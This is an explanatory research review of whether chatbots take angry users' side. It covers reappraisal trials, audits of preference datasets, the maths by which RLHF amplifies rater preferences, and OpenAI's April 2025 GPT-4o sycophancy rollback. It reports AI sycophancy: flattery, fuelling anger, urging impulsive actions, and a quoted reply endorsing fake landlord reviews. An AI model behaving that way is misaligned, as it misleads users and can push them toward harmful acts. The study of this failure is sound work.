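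The trial also found a clear advantage for a supposedly human partner, while Hu and colleagues found none and Raveendhran and Foulk found that people did better with AI. The choice of human may explain part of the difference. Emily Carter had professional credentials, whereas the humans in Raveendhran and Foulk's studies were strangers or co-workers whose opinion people might fear. Li and Shih also excluded 87 people who did not believe that Emily was real. Those people may have been more sceptical in general, and similar sceptics remained in the AI groups.

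Two smaller studies had people rate their feelings before and after a session. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, tested a chatbot on 100 employees of a large technology company. It asked questions, such as whether the event justified how strongly they reacted, and left them to find a new interpretation themselves. Their stress about the situation fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The chatbot in *Rewriting the Self* (2026) wrote new interpretations for people. Emotional intensity fell by 1.39 points out of 10, and three-quarters of people reported some decrease. Participants liked suggestions that gave them something concrete to do but rejected ones that sounded like orders.

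The two studies measured different things in different people, so comparing them doesn't show that supplying an interpretation works better than asking for one. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell what caused the before-and-after changes in either study.

### One session after a breakup

Only one of these reappraisal trials followed people for more than a day. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot called *overit* on 254 adults in the United States and Britain whose breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average. About half had one conversation of roughly 20 minutes with the chatbot, and the others only answered surveys.

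The chatbot first asked what had happened and looked for beliefs such as "I'll never find love again". It then went through the evidence for and against one of these beliefs, asked "what if" questions that suggested other explanations, and helped the person put into words what had changed. Menzel and colleagues worried that a language model told to both validate and challenge people would drift into validating them. They therefore gave the model that wrote the replies only the instructions for the current stage, and used a separate call to the same model to check whether the conversation was making progress. The chatbot could not ask "what if" questions until it had identified a belief to work on.

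A week later, distress about the breakup had fallen by 9.23 points among people who had used the chatbot and by 3.68 among those who had not, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about five weeks, distress had fallen by 9.84 and 7.26 points respectively, and the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations. It shrank because the people who had not used the chatbot partly caught up, while those who had used it kept their gains. The conversation may therefore have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

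That benefit would still be worth having, but the trial probably overstates it. About a third of participants did not complete the survey after a week, and people who found the chatbot useless may have been more likely to drop out. Chatbot users also saw a "breakup recovery score" in the app, which could have affected their later answers. The comparison group did not see this score. They also had no conversation, so a chatbot that simply listened might have done as well. Menzel and colleagues say they would like to test this next. They also cite a study of 12 short digital programmes for depression. Nearly all of them helped immediately, but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

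Breakup distress also differs from anger, and reappraisal can shift blame toward oneself or toward someone else. One participant reported no longer blaming themselves and realising that "I was failed by someone I trusted". That may well be true, and the realisation probably made the person less miserable, but it resembles the endorsing reply to Maya about Tom. A chatbot that relieves guilt by finding fault with somebody else could reduce distress in some people but make others angrier, and the trial did not measure anger separately.

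### The missing trial

People improve most clearly within minutes of a conversation, when they report less anger and stress, or feel understood. Over three weeks, agreement from a chatbot did not improve well-being and slightly reduced satisfaction with other people. In one trial, a benefit from reappraisal lasted about five weeks, but most of the participants were not angry. No experiment covers the days after an angry conversation, when Maya would find out whether she was still angry and whether she regretted what she had done.

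To fill this gap, researchers could recruit people as they open a chatbot to complain about someone, and randomly assign them to one of three kinds of reply. All three would begin by acknowledging the feeling. The first would then invite the person to say more, the second would endorse the person's account, and the third would suggest another way of looking at it. A fourth group would wait a week before getting access to the chatbot, to show how fast anger fades by itself. The researchers could score the replies for soothing, endorsing and reframing, as Chi and colleagues did, to check that the three groups received different kinds of reply.

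The trial would have to be large. If the differences are about 0.2 standard deviations, like the effect of adding validation in Li and Shih's experiment, it would need 400 people in each group, by Bushman's calculation. If a third drop out within a week, as in the breakup trial, the researchers would need to start with about 600 per group, or 2,400 in all. Paying people to stay would help. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a bonus, and 84% of their chatbot users completed all 12 sessions.

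A chatbot that endorses what people say could also do harm in such a trial. Cheng and colleagues limited the risk by using fairly minor past conflicts and telling people afterwards that the chatbot's opinion had been part of the experiment. In a trial with fresh grievances, the chatbot could be set up to agree about who was to blame but never encourage anyone to act. That would be safer, but endorsements such as "Send it", the sort that worry people most, would go untested.

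Participants would rate the reply immediately, as users do now, and report their anger then, the next day and a week later. The researchers could also remind them of the offender before the last anger rating, to test recovery as well as relief. They could then check whether the replies people rated highest also left them least angry a week later. They would also need to ask what people had done in the meantime, because measuring only anger could miss differences between the replies. Maya, for example, might recover equally well after any of the replies but send the email only after the endorsing one.

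## Whether raters prefer replies that take the angry user's side

Raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, but the strength of that preference depends on who is rating. It looks strongest among people voting on replies to their own messages, and it almost disappears among annotators in a project about people's differing values. People reading a stranger's complaint often don't notice that a reply has taken sides. No public dataset seems to identify votes from people who were angry at the time, which would be the most useful votes for understanding Maya's case.

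### Three people who might rate the reply

Suppose the chatbot sends Maya the endorsing reply, which says Tom knew exactly what he was doing. Maya could rate it herself. She was at the presentation, is furious and wants someone to believe her. The experiment with approving and disapproving chatbots suggests she would favor this reply, since people discussing their own conflicts rated the approving chatbot about half a point higher out of 7.

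The rater might instead be a stranger with dozens of conversations to get through that afternoon. Strangers have no grudge against Tom, so they get no satisfaction from seeing him blamed. But they also know nothing about him and may not consider whether the reply is fair to him.

Annotators with detailed instructions don't know Maya either, but they have a rule to apply. Those told to pick the more helpful reply may try to guess what Maya would like. If the rule is instead to mark down replies that present guesses about motives as facts, they should rate the reply that takes Maya's side lower.

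Developers can draw on all three kinds of rating, and a finding about one kind of rater may not hold for another.

### An audit of three datasets

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people choose the more agreeable of two replies. (This is a team at Meta, not the team that tested a reappraisal chatbot on office workers.) They used three collections of human choices:

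- Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public, who compare two replies on an open platform. The replies usually come from different models.
- For HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves.
- For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies. Its creators designed it to study differences in people's values.

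The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783. A language model then rated how each reply treated those claims on a seven-step scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission of a relevant concern (4), implicit agreement (5) and explicit agreement (6). The reply blaming Tom would presumably score 6, and the one asking whether the names could have dropped out would score 1 or 2. The team calls the top two steps "validation", but they concern the user's claims rather than feelings, so they are closer to endorsement.

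For each pair, the team compared the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. For Community Alignment, they split each four-way choice into three pairs. Their main measure, the margin, is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The margin would be about zero if raters ignored agreement and it wasn't correlated with anything else they liked.

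| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Margin (points) | Equal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties are the most common result in all three datasets. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Raters in the first two datasets do lean toward agreement, but a strong preference would produce much more lopsided numbers.

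The scores are noisy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade the replies, and any two of the three graders gave the same answer about which reply was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, in only 54% to 61% of pairs. The margin was still positive in every dataset for all three graders. Random grading errors would tend to pull the margins towards zero, so the true lean may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

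The margin also doesn't measure how far apart two replies are. Someone who picks a neutral reply over a polite challenge counts the same as someone who picks outright agreement over a flat contradiction. A positive margin could therefore come from people who dislike being contradicted but don't particularly want the chatbot to take their side.

### When the user doesn't deserve agreement

To separate flattery from accurate agreement, the team labelled each claim by how well the evidence supports it. An invalid claim is wrong, and a contested claim is one reasonable people disagree about. An unverifiable claim concerns the user's own experience, which no outsider can check. The paper's example is "My boss yelled at me today", and Maya's account of the presentation would be unverifiable too.

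They also labelled how open the user seemed to disagreement. Low openness means that the user signals a wish for validation, is defensive or emotionally charged, or treats the matter as settled. Maya's message fits all of that. These are the margins for some of the groups, in percentage points:

| Type of claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
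| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Valid, low openness | +21.8 | +19.3 | +8.6 |
| Unverifiable, low openness | +17.2 | +5.6 | −1.4 |
| Unverifiable, high openness | +5.3 | +8.4 | −0.9 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasise that raters often favour agreement where it is appropriate, as with valid factual claims. They think this weakens the simple explanation that human raters teach chatbots to flatter. That seems right for factual questions, but it doesn't fit the Chatbot Arena votes on moral and interpersonal claims. When a user was wrong about how people should treat each other, voters still tended to choose the reply that agreed more, and by a larger margin than when the user's claim was contested.

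The rows on unverifiable claims come closest to an angry person complaining about a colleague. In Chatbot Arena, where real users voted, the margin in favor of agreement was more than three times as large when the user seemed closed to disagreement (the message was defensive or emotional) as when the user seemed open to it. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of the user, the margin was slightly smaller when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

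That is what we would expect if upset people rate differently from everyone else, but low openness to disagreement is a rough stand-in for anger, since it also covers someone who insists on the wrong date for a battle. Some of the groups may also be small, because the team reported any with more than 100 pairs. In a group of 100 with half the pairs tied, chance alone could move the margin by about 13 points in either direction. The slightly negative figures for Community Alignment are therefore weak evidence that its annotators disliked agreement.

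The audit also counted replies that agreed with the user inappropriately and replies that challenged a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, only the chosen reply agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did so in 8.8%. Voters were much less forgiving of replies that wrongly challenged the user. Only the chosen reply did this in 2.2% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did so in 6.3%. When just one of the two replies made a given mistake, it lost about three-quarters of the time if it had wrongly challenged the user, but slightly less than half the time if it had wrongly agreed.

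Much of Chatbot Arena raters' preference for replies that side with the user may therefore be a reasonable dislike of unfair contradiction. If Tom did take the credit on purpose, Maya would be right to mark down a reply that made excuses for him, but she would probably mark it down just as much if he hadn't.

### Why the datasets differ

One explanation is the role each project gave its raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may choose whichever reply they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who imagined themselves as the user, fall in between. The margins follow that order for invalid moral claims and for unverifiable claims from users who seemed closed to disagreement.

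As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The crowdworkers in HH-RLHF may become more careful when a bad answer could hurt someone, while Chatbot Arena users may want reassurance more when they have a serious problem of their own. This is a guess, because the conversations in the two datasets also differed.

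Moral or interpersonal claims appear in 12.6% of HH-RLHF examples, 18.1% of Chatbot Arena examples and 30.2% of Community Alignment examples. HH-RLHF is mostly about factual matters, so its overall margin of 10.6 points, the largest of the three, is weak evidence of how people rate replies to a grievance.

The datasets also differ in the replies raters choose between. Chatbot Arena voters usually compare replies from two different models, and if the better model is also more agreeable, a vote for quality will look like a vote for agreement. In Community Alignment, the replies were equally agreeable in about 70% of pairs, so annotators often couldn't choose a more agreeable one.

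Language doesn't seem to explain the gap. In the English part of Community Alignment, the margin was just 0.7 points. Its American annotators leaned towards agreement on contested moral claims (+5.0) and away from it on contested claims that users made about themselves (−14.2), although both groups were fairly small.

In a cleaner test, people who had just complained about somebody would choose between two replies, and strangers and annotators with instructions would then judge the same pairs. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

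### Earlier evidence, and the difference between comfort and agreement

The idea that raters reward agreement goes back at least to 2023, when Sharma and colleagues analysed the HH-RLHF dataset. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that analysis found that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Later papers often cite this result to explain why chatbots flatter people. The new audit of the same dataset also found that raters leaned towards agreement, but that they often favoured agreement with claims that were true.

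In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at more personal conversations. They measured three behaviours in chosen and rejected replies: validation (comforting language about the user's emotions and perspective), indirectness (hedging or vague suggestions instead of clear guidance) and framing (accepting the user's assumptions without questioning them). Several of these researchers also worked on the experiments with approving and disapproving chatbots.

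The study compared replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets (LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM), and 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice requests: chosen | Advice requests: rejected | HH-RLHF: chosen | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

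The differences in validation and indirectness were small but statistically significant. The difference in framing, the closest of the three to endorsement, was not significant. In these datasets, people seem to have rewarded kindness and tact more than agreement with the user's version of events.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. This follows from their definition, which includes emotional validation. The result is less worrying if telling Maya "Of course you're furious" is harmless. But they didn't check whether raters preferred replies that cleared the user of blame in a conflict, although they measured that behaviour elsewhere in the paper. An average over all kinds of advice could also hide a preference that appears only in quarrels, where Chatbot Arena voters showed one.

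UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI system, so they don't show what people prefer. The dataset probably had little influence on the result, because it supplied only 99 of the 1,404 advice requests in an earlier version of the analysis, in *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in three small open models that distinguishes agreeing with a user's stated opinion from disagreeing with it. They then measured how strongly the models' training data activated the pattern, which doesn't require a language model's opinion of each reply. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen replies activated the pattern more on average than the rejected ones. However, they extracted the pattern from questions about politics, philosophy and language technology, so it may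 not detect a reply that blames an absent colleague.

### Strangers often miss endorsement

The most direct evidence about emotional conversations comes from Chi and colleagues, who had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts either with no assigned role or in the role of a close friend or therapist. About half the posts came from venting forums and half from advice forums. The researchers left out posts containing words like "vent" or "advice", so the model had to respond to what people wrote rather than to a label.

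Replies to venting posts scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on Endorse than replies to requests for advice, and 0.58 higher on Soothe. The difference on Endorse shrank to 0.23 when the researchers accounted for the post's length, topic, negative emotion and conflict with other people. Different people wrote most of the venting and advice posts, so some other difference between the two groups could still explain the gap.

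The assigned role changed the replies too. This table shows the change from having no role, in standard deviations:

| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Playing either a friend or a therapist made the model more comforting, but as a friend it took the user's side more and offered fewer new perspectives, while as a therapist it did the opposite. The gap in endorsement between the two roles was 0.19 standard deviations wider for venting posts. A user who tells a chatbot to act like a friend and then complains about someone combines the two conditions that produced the most endorsement.

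Most of this endorsement was calm. The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to state a guess about someone's motives, or about how things would turn out, as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree with the user about who was to blame. They were not reliably more likely to intensify the emotion. A gentle, sensible-sounding reply could include "They clearly don't respect you", an example from the scoring guide.

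Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to rate the replies. Each read one post and its three replies, in random order, without being told that an AI had written the replies. Across 30 posts, each reply got about three ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating for helpfulness was 2.87 for the friend role, 2.78 for the therapist role and 2.73 for no role. The average ratings for desirability were 2.93, 2.67 and 2.77, respectively. No difference between roles was statistically significant.

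The same people filled in a simplified version of the nine-behaviour checklist. To see how much they missed, the researchers compared their answers with those of two annotators trained in counselling, who had scored 60 of the replies. The trained annotators agreed that an endorsing behaviour was present in 30 instances, and a majority of the ordinary raters spotted it in 18 of them (60%). The equivalent figures were 86% for soothing and 67% for reframing.

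With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators also had trouble with endorsement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on how much of it a reply contained was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing. But both annotators agreed on the 30 instances, so these were presumably among the clearer ones. Ordinary raters missed many of them even with a checklist that asked about endorsement, and someone who only has to choose the better reply would have no such prompt.

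### Why indifference still matters

People may like endorsement even though the friend's and therapist's replies got similar ratings. The friend's replies endorsed more, but the therapist's soothed and reframed more, and raters may have liked that just as much.

The test was also too coarse to detect a modest preference. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the friend and the therapist as equally helpful if their ratings differed by less than half a point. If raters took a whole point off every reply that presented a guess as a fact, and the friend's replies did this 13 percentage points more often, as in the full set, the friend's average would drop by only 0.13 points relative to the therapist's. A preference for endorsement could be just as hard to detect. To measure it, researchers would need pairs of replies that differ only in endorsement.

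Indifferent raters would be better than raters who prefer endorsement, but they wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of replies that are identical except that one blames Tom and the other leaves his motives open. If they choose the blaming reply 600 times, a reward model trained on their choices will score blame more highly, and the chatbot will learn to blame people more often. If they choose it 500 times, the reward model will learn nothing about blame, and the chatbot will go on blaming people as often as it did before.

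How often the model takes the angry user's side depends on the rest of its training. If it does so too often, votes from raters who have no preference between the two kinds of reply will neither alert the developer nor make it less frequent.

Even if raters are indifferent to endorsement, training could increase it if it tends to accompany something they like. For example, a reward model might score agreement higher because it often appears with warmth. This looks less likely for the replies that Chi and colleagues studied, where Endorse and Soothe were almost unrelated. The risk would be greater with a chatbot that took sides whenever it was being kind.

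### Votes from angry people

There doesn't seem to be a public dataset that records how angry users felt, what had happened to them and which reply they chose, although companies could probably assemble something similar from their own logs. People in the approving-chatbot experiment rated replies about their own conflicts, but those conflicts were in the past, and participants weren't selected for being angry.

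Researchers could adapt the method used in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), in which people chatted with an AI as they normally would and wrote down their reaction to each reply, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. Researchers would only need to add a question about how angry the participants were, and at whom.

Without such data, we can only infer how anger affects votes from what is known about when people give feedback. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs buttons in scenarios with unhelpful or irrelevant replies. In scenarios that seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful reply, some first looked for another way to report the problem.

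For Maya, this would put the reappraising reply at a disadvantage. If its question about merged slides irritates her, she will feel it straight away and may click thumbs-down, which seems to mean "unhelpful". If the endorsing reply harms her, she will find out after she has sent the email, when she has other things to worry about and is unlikely to scroll back to rate Friday's message.

But people who dislike a reply may also leave without rating it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports that when a chatbot misunderstood what participants wanted, they tended to withdraw instead of giving more precise feedback. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), messages that showed frustration with ChatGPT's answers were among the strongest signs that a person was about to stop using it. Those people were annoyed with the chatbot, not a colleague, but a chatbot that seems to defend Tom could easily annoy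 Maya too. If she leaves without rating the reply, the company gets no negative rating for reappraisal.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 angry people get an endorsing reply and another 1,000 get a reappraising one. In each group, 600 people like the reply and 400 don't, and 5% of those who like it click thumbs-up, so each reply gets 30 thumbs-up. Being contradicted annoys people, so 5% of those who dislike the reappraising reply click thumbs-down, giving it 20 thumbs-down. Those who dislike the endorsing reply just find it useless, and only 1% of them click thumbs-down, giving it 4. The endorsing reply gets 88% approval and the reappraising reply gets 60%, although the same number of people liked each.

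If the people annoyed by reappraisal were the ones who left silently, the result would be reversed. Nobody outside the companies can say which is closer to the truth, and the companies may not know either if they look only at clicks. They could find out by asking a random sample of users to rate a reply, instead of waiting for volunteers, and counting how many had closed the window before they were asked.

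## How training turns ratings into agreement

The harder a developer trains a chatbot for high scores, the more strongly it picks up a slight preference for agreement among raters. The model that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 seems to have picked up such a preference, although the company blamed a combination of changes. But chatbots also learn to agree from AI judges and from ordinary human writing, and they agree more when they have been given information about the user. Users' votes are therefore a plausible cause of the problem but probably not the only one.

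### From votes to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each reply has a score, called its reward, and only the difference between two rewards affects which reply is likely to win. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of that difference:

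P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is A's reward minus B's, and exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores until these chances fit the recorded votes as closely as possible.

The reward difference d can also be calculated from wins and losses, since it is the natural logarithm of A's wins divided by its losses. In Chatbot Arena, when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable reply's win rate was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Splitting the ties evenly gives a win rate of 61.7%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.48.

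### From scores to habits

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies with high rewards, but limits how far it can change. Without a limit, the chatbot could drift into strange replies that happen to score well, because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it learned from. The usual limit is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from those of the original model. Training aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

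average reward − beta × KL divergence

The developer chooses beta. A high beta keeps the chatbot close to the original model, and a low beta lets it go further in pursuit of reward. The problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each reply is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / beta). For two kinds of reply, that means:

new odds = original odds × exp(d / beta)

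Suppose that before this training, 30% of a chatbot's replies to people like Maya endorsed the user's account. The odds of endorsement, which are the probability that a reply endorses the account divided by the probability that it doesn't, are then 0.43. With a reward difference of 0.48 and a beta of 0.5, training multiplies these odds by 2.6, which raises the share of endorsing replies to about 53%. With a beta of 0.1, it multiplies them by roughly 120, which raises the share to 98%.

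| Margin for the more agreeable reply | Win rate | Reward difference | Endorsing replies at beta = 0.5 | Endorsing replies at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +23.4 points (Chatbot Arena, invalid moral claims) | 61.7% | 0.48 | 53% | 98% |
| 0 points | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| −2.3 points (Community Alignment, same type of claim) | 48.9% | −0.05 | 28% | 21% |

Voters in the first row preferred the less agreeable reply 38% of the time. A chatbot that matched that split would endorse the user in 62% of replies. At a beta of 0.1, the trained chatbot endorses the user in 98%, because training rewards whichever kind of reply scores higher and gives no credit for representing the minority.

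Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the votes, but this doesn't avoid the effect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the best-known way to do this, derives its method from the same two formulas. A reply's reward equals beta times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that prompt. So the votes imply the same ideal chatbot with or without a separate reward model.

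### What the illustration leaves out

The calculation assumes that replies differ only in endorsement. Accuracy, length and warmth also affect the score, and the Chatbot Arena margin may partly reflect those qualities. The calculation also assumes that the developer trains only on votes about invalid moral claims. A real reward model is trained on many kinds of conversation, so its scores for replies to Maya will depend partly on votes about homework and computer code.

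Splitting the ties evenly makes the first row a conservative estimate. A tie here is a pair of equally agreeable replies, so the vote on it contains no information about whether voters prefer agreement. (*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) deals with a different kind of tie, where the voter calls a draw.) If ties were as common for these claims as in Chatbot Arena overall, the more agreeable reply would win about 74% of the other pairs. At a beta of 0.5, 78% of the trained chatbot's replies would then endorse the user, instead of 53%. The last row is less reliable, because a margin of −2.3 points could easily be chance, and a low beta magnifies chance as much as a real preference.

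Real training also stops short of the ideal solution. Developers have limited data and computing time, and they are adjusting one network that has to answer every prompt, so they can't set the odds for each prompt separately. Some of these imperfections weaken the effect, but others could strengthen it, for instance if training leads the chatbot to a style of reply that the reward model scores too highly.

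Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their beta is the inverse of the one used here.) Under the ideal solution, training makes a behaviour more common on a given prompt exactly when exp(reward / beta) is higher on average for replies that show it than for replies that don't. When beta is high, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When beta is low, the highest-scoring replies dominate each average, so a few endorsing replies with exceptional scores could make endorsement more common even if most endorsing replies scored badly.

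How strongly raters prefer one reply over another also matters. In most comparisons, they might slightly prefer endorsing replies that blame Tom, but almost unanimously reject the few that tell Maya to send the email. Those strong rejections could outweigh all the slight preferences and leave endorsing replies with the lower average reward.

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 128 replies to each, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake. Publicly available reward models usually gave the corrections a higher average score, but they scored the agreeing replies higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

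To test whether the scores predicted behaviour, the researchers had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often as the number of replies increased. On the other questions, it agreed less often. This supports the basic mechanism, though selecting replies is not the same as retraining a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Sharma's team also found an effect in training, where optimising Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a model of human preferences increased some sycophantic behaviours.

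Shapira and colleagues used questions with known answers, so a reward model could score a correction higher for being accurate. A reward model can't check whether Tom left Maya's name off on purpose. Accuracy may therefore do less to counter a preference for agreement when a user complains about a colleague than when they ask about geography.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI started rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

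OpenAI said the new model was flattering people, fuelling their anger, "validating doubts" and "urging impulsive actions". The endorsing reply to Maya does at least two of those things.

OpenAI says that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably amplified sycophancy, because user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believes the changes in the update weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

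Under the formula, such a balance could easily be upset. In an invented example, users' votes add 0.48 to the reward of an endorsing reply and the primary signal subtracts 0.48. These cancel out, so the share of endorsing replies stays at 30%. If the developer then halves the weight of the primary signal, endorsing replies gain a net advantage of 0.24. With a beta of 0.1, their share rises to about 82%, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

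The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI was also changing how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial individually. It found that memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect. The company tests many of its changes separately before combining them, so it may be able to work out how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, but its account gives no breakdown.

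OpenAI had tested the combined model before releasing it, and most of the results were good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

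The A/B test was badly suited to catching this mistake because it measured thumbs-up rates, preferences between replies and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on those measures, whether or not it helps anyone. OpenAI needed evidence that didn't depend on approval, but it had only the misgivings of a few testers.

In an earlier post about the episode, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback can reflect a user's relief rather than their recovery. Willison at first suspected a line in the system prompt that told the model to match the user's "vibe", but OpenAI later confirmed that it was not the cause.

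*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar problem with thumbs-up data from real conversations. It flagged conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, which roughly means that the AI might undermine their judgement. When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than users did overall. This doesn't prove that they did so because the AI agreed with them, but a company that trained on these ratings would be rewarding conversations that it had reason to worry about.

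Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings of replies to their own messages makes models more sycophantic than training on strangers' ratings, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, a company that moves from paid raters to its own users, as OpenAI partly did, would make its models more sycophantic.

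### When an AI judge does the rating

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee less agreement, because a lot depends on the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for instructions that would make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They began with about 3,600 values that appear in real conversations with AI, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and used an automated search to pick out 20 that were likely to have this effect.

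The team then had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a scoring rubric for each value. The request asked it to describe good qualities and did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics still favoured endorsing the user's views. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The rubric for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

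The researchers used each rubric to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The model wrote several replies to each prompt, a judge scored them against the rubric, and training made the replies that scored above their average more likely. For comparison, they trained another copy on a rubric that favoured the opposite of each value.

They tested the results for inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge something that called for it. In one of their worked examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months while a tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings with reviews from several fake accounts. A sycophantic reply sympathises, then endorses the plan by saying that posting reviews across platforms is just sharing what happened. A good reply also says that the anger makes sense, but it distinguishes an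 honest warning from fake reviews and suggests reporting the landlord.

After 1,000 steps of training, the models trained on the 20 rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had grown from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and it was still growing. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

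But the team had chosen the values because they expected them to cause problems. When the team tried 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The effect was also small compared with the 37.89% rate of inappropriate agreement in a model trained with a neutral judge. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding rubric can teach a model to agree. It doesn't show how often companies write such rubrics, or how a much larger model would respond to one.

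### How recent models respond to pressure

Models agree inappropriately more often with people who seem closed to disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, on about 3,300 invented messages. The models agreed inappropriately with an average of 34.2% of messages from users who seemed defensive, upset or certain, and 14.0% of messages from users who invited criticism. The two groups of messages also differed in other ways, and the grader considered the user's openness when deciding what counted as inappropriate. Overall rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models.

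Emotion may not make the difference. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models eight versions of the same situations. One version was neutral, and others added a line in which the user asked for reassurance, expressed distress or said that other people agreed. Some tests asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement based on an unsupported assumption, such as that a man only wanted another excuse to lecture the writer. Others asked for a verdict on forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

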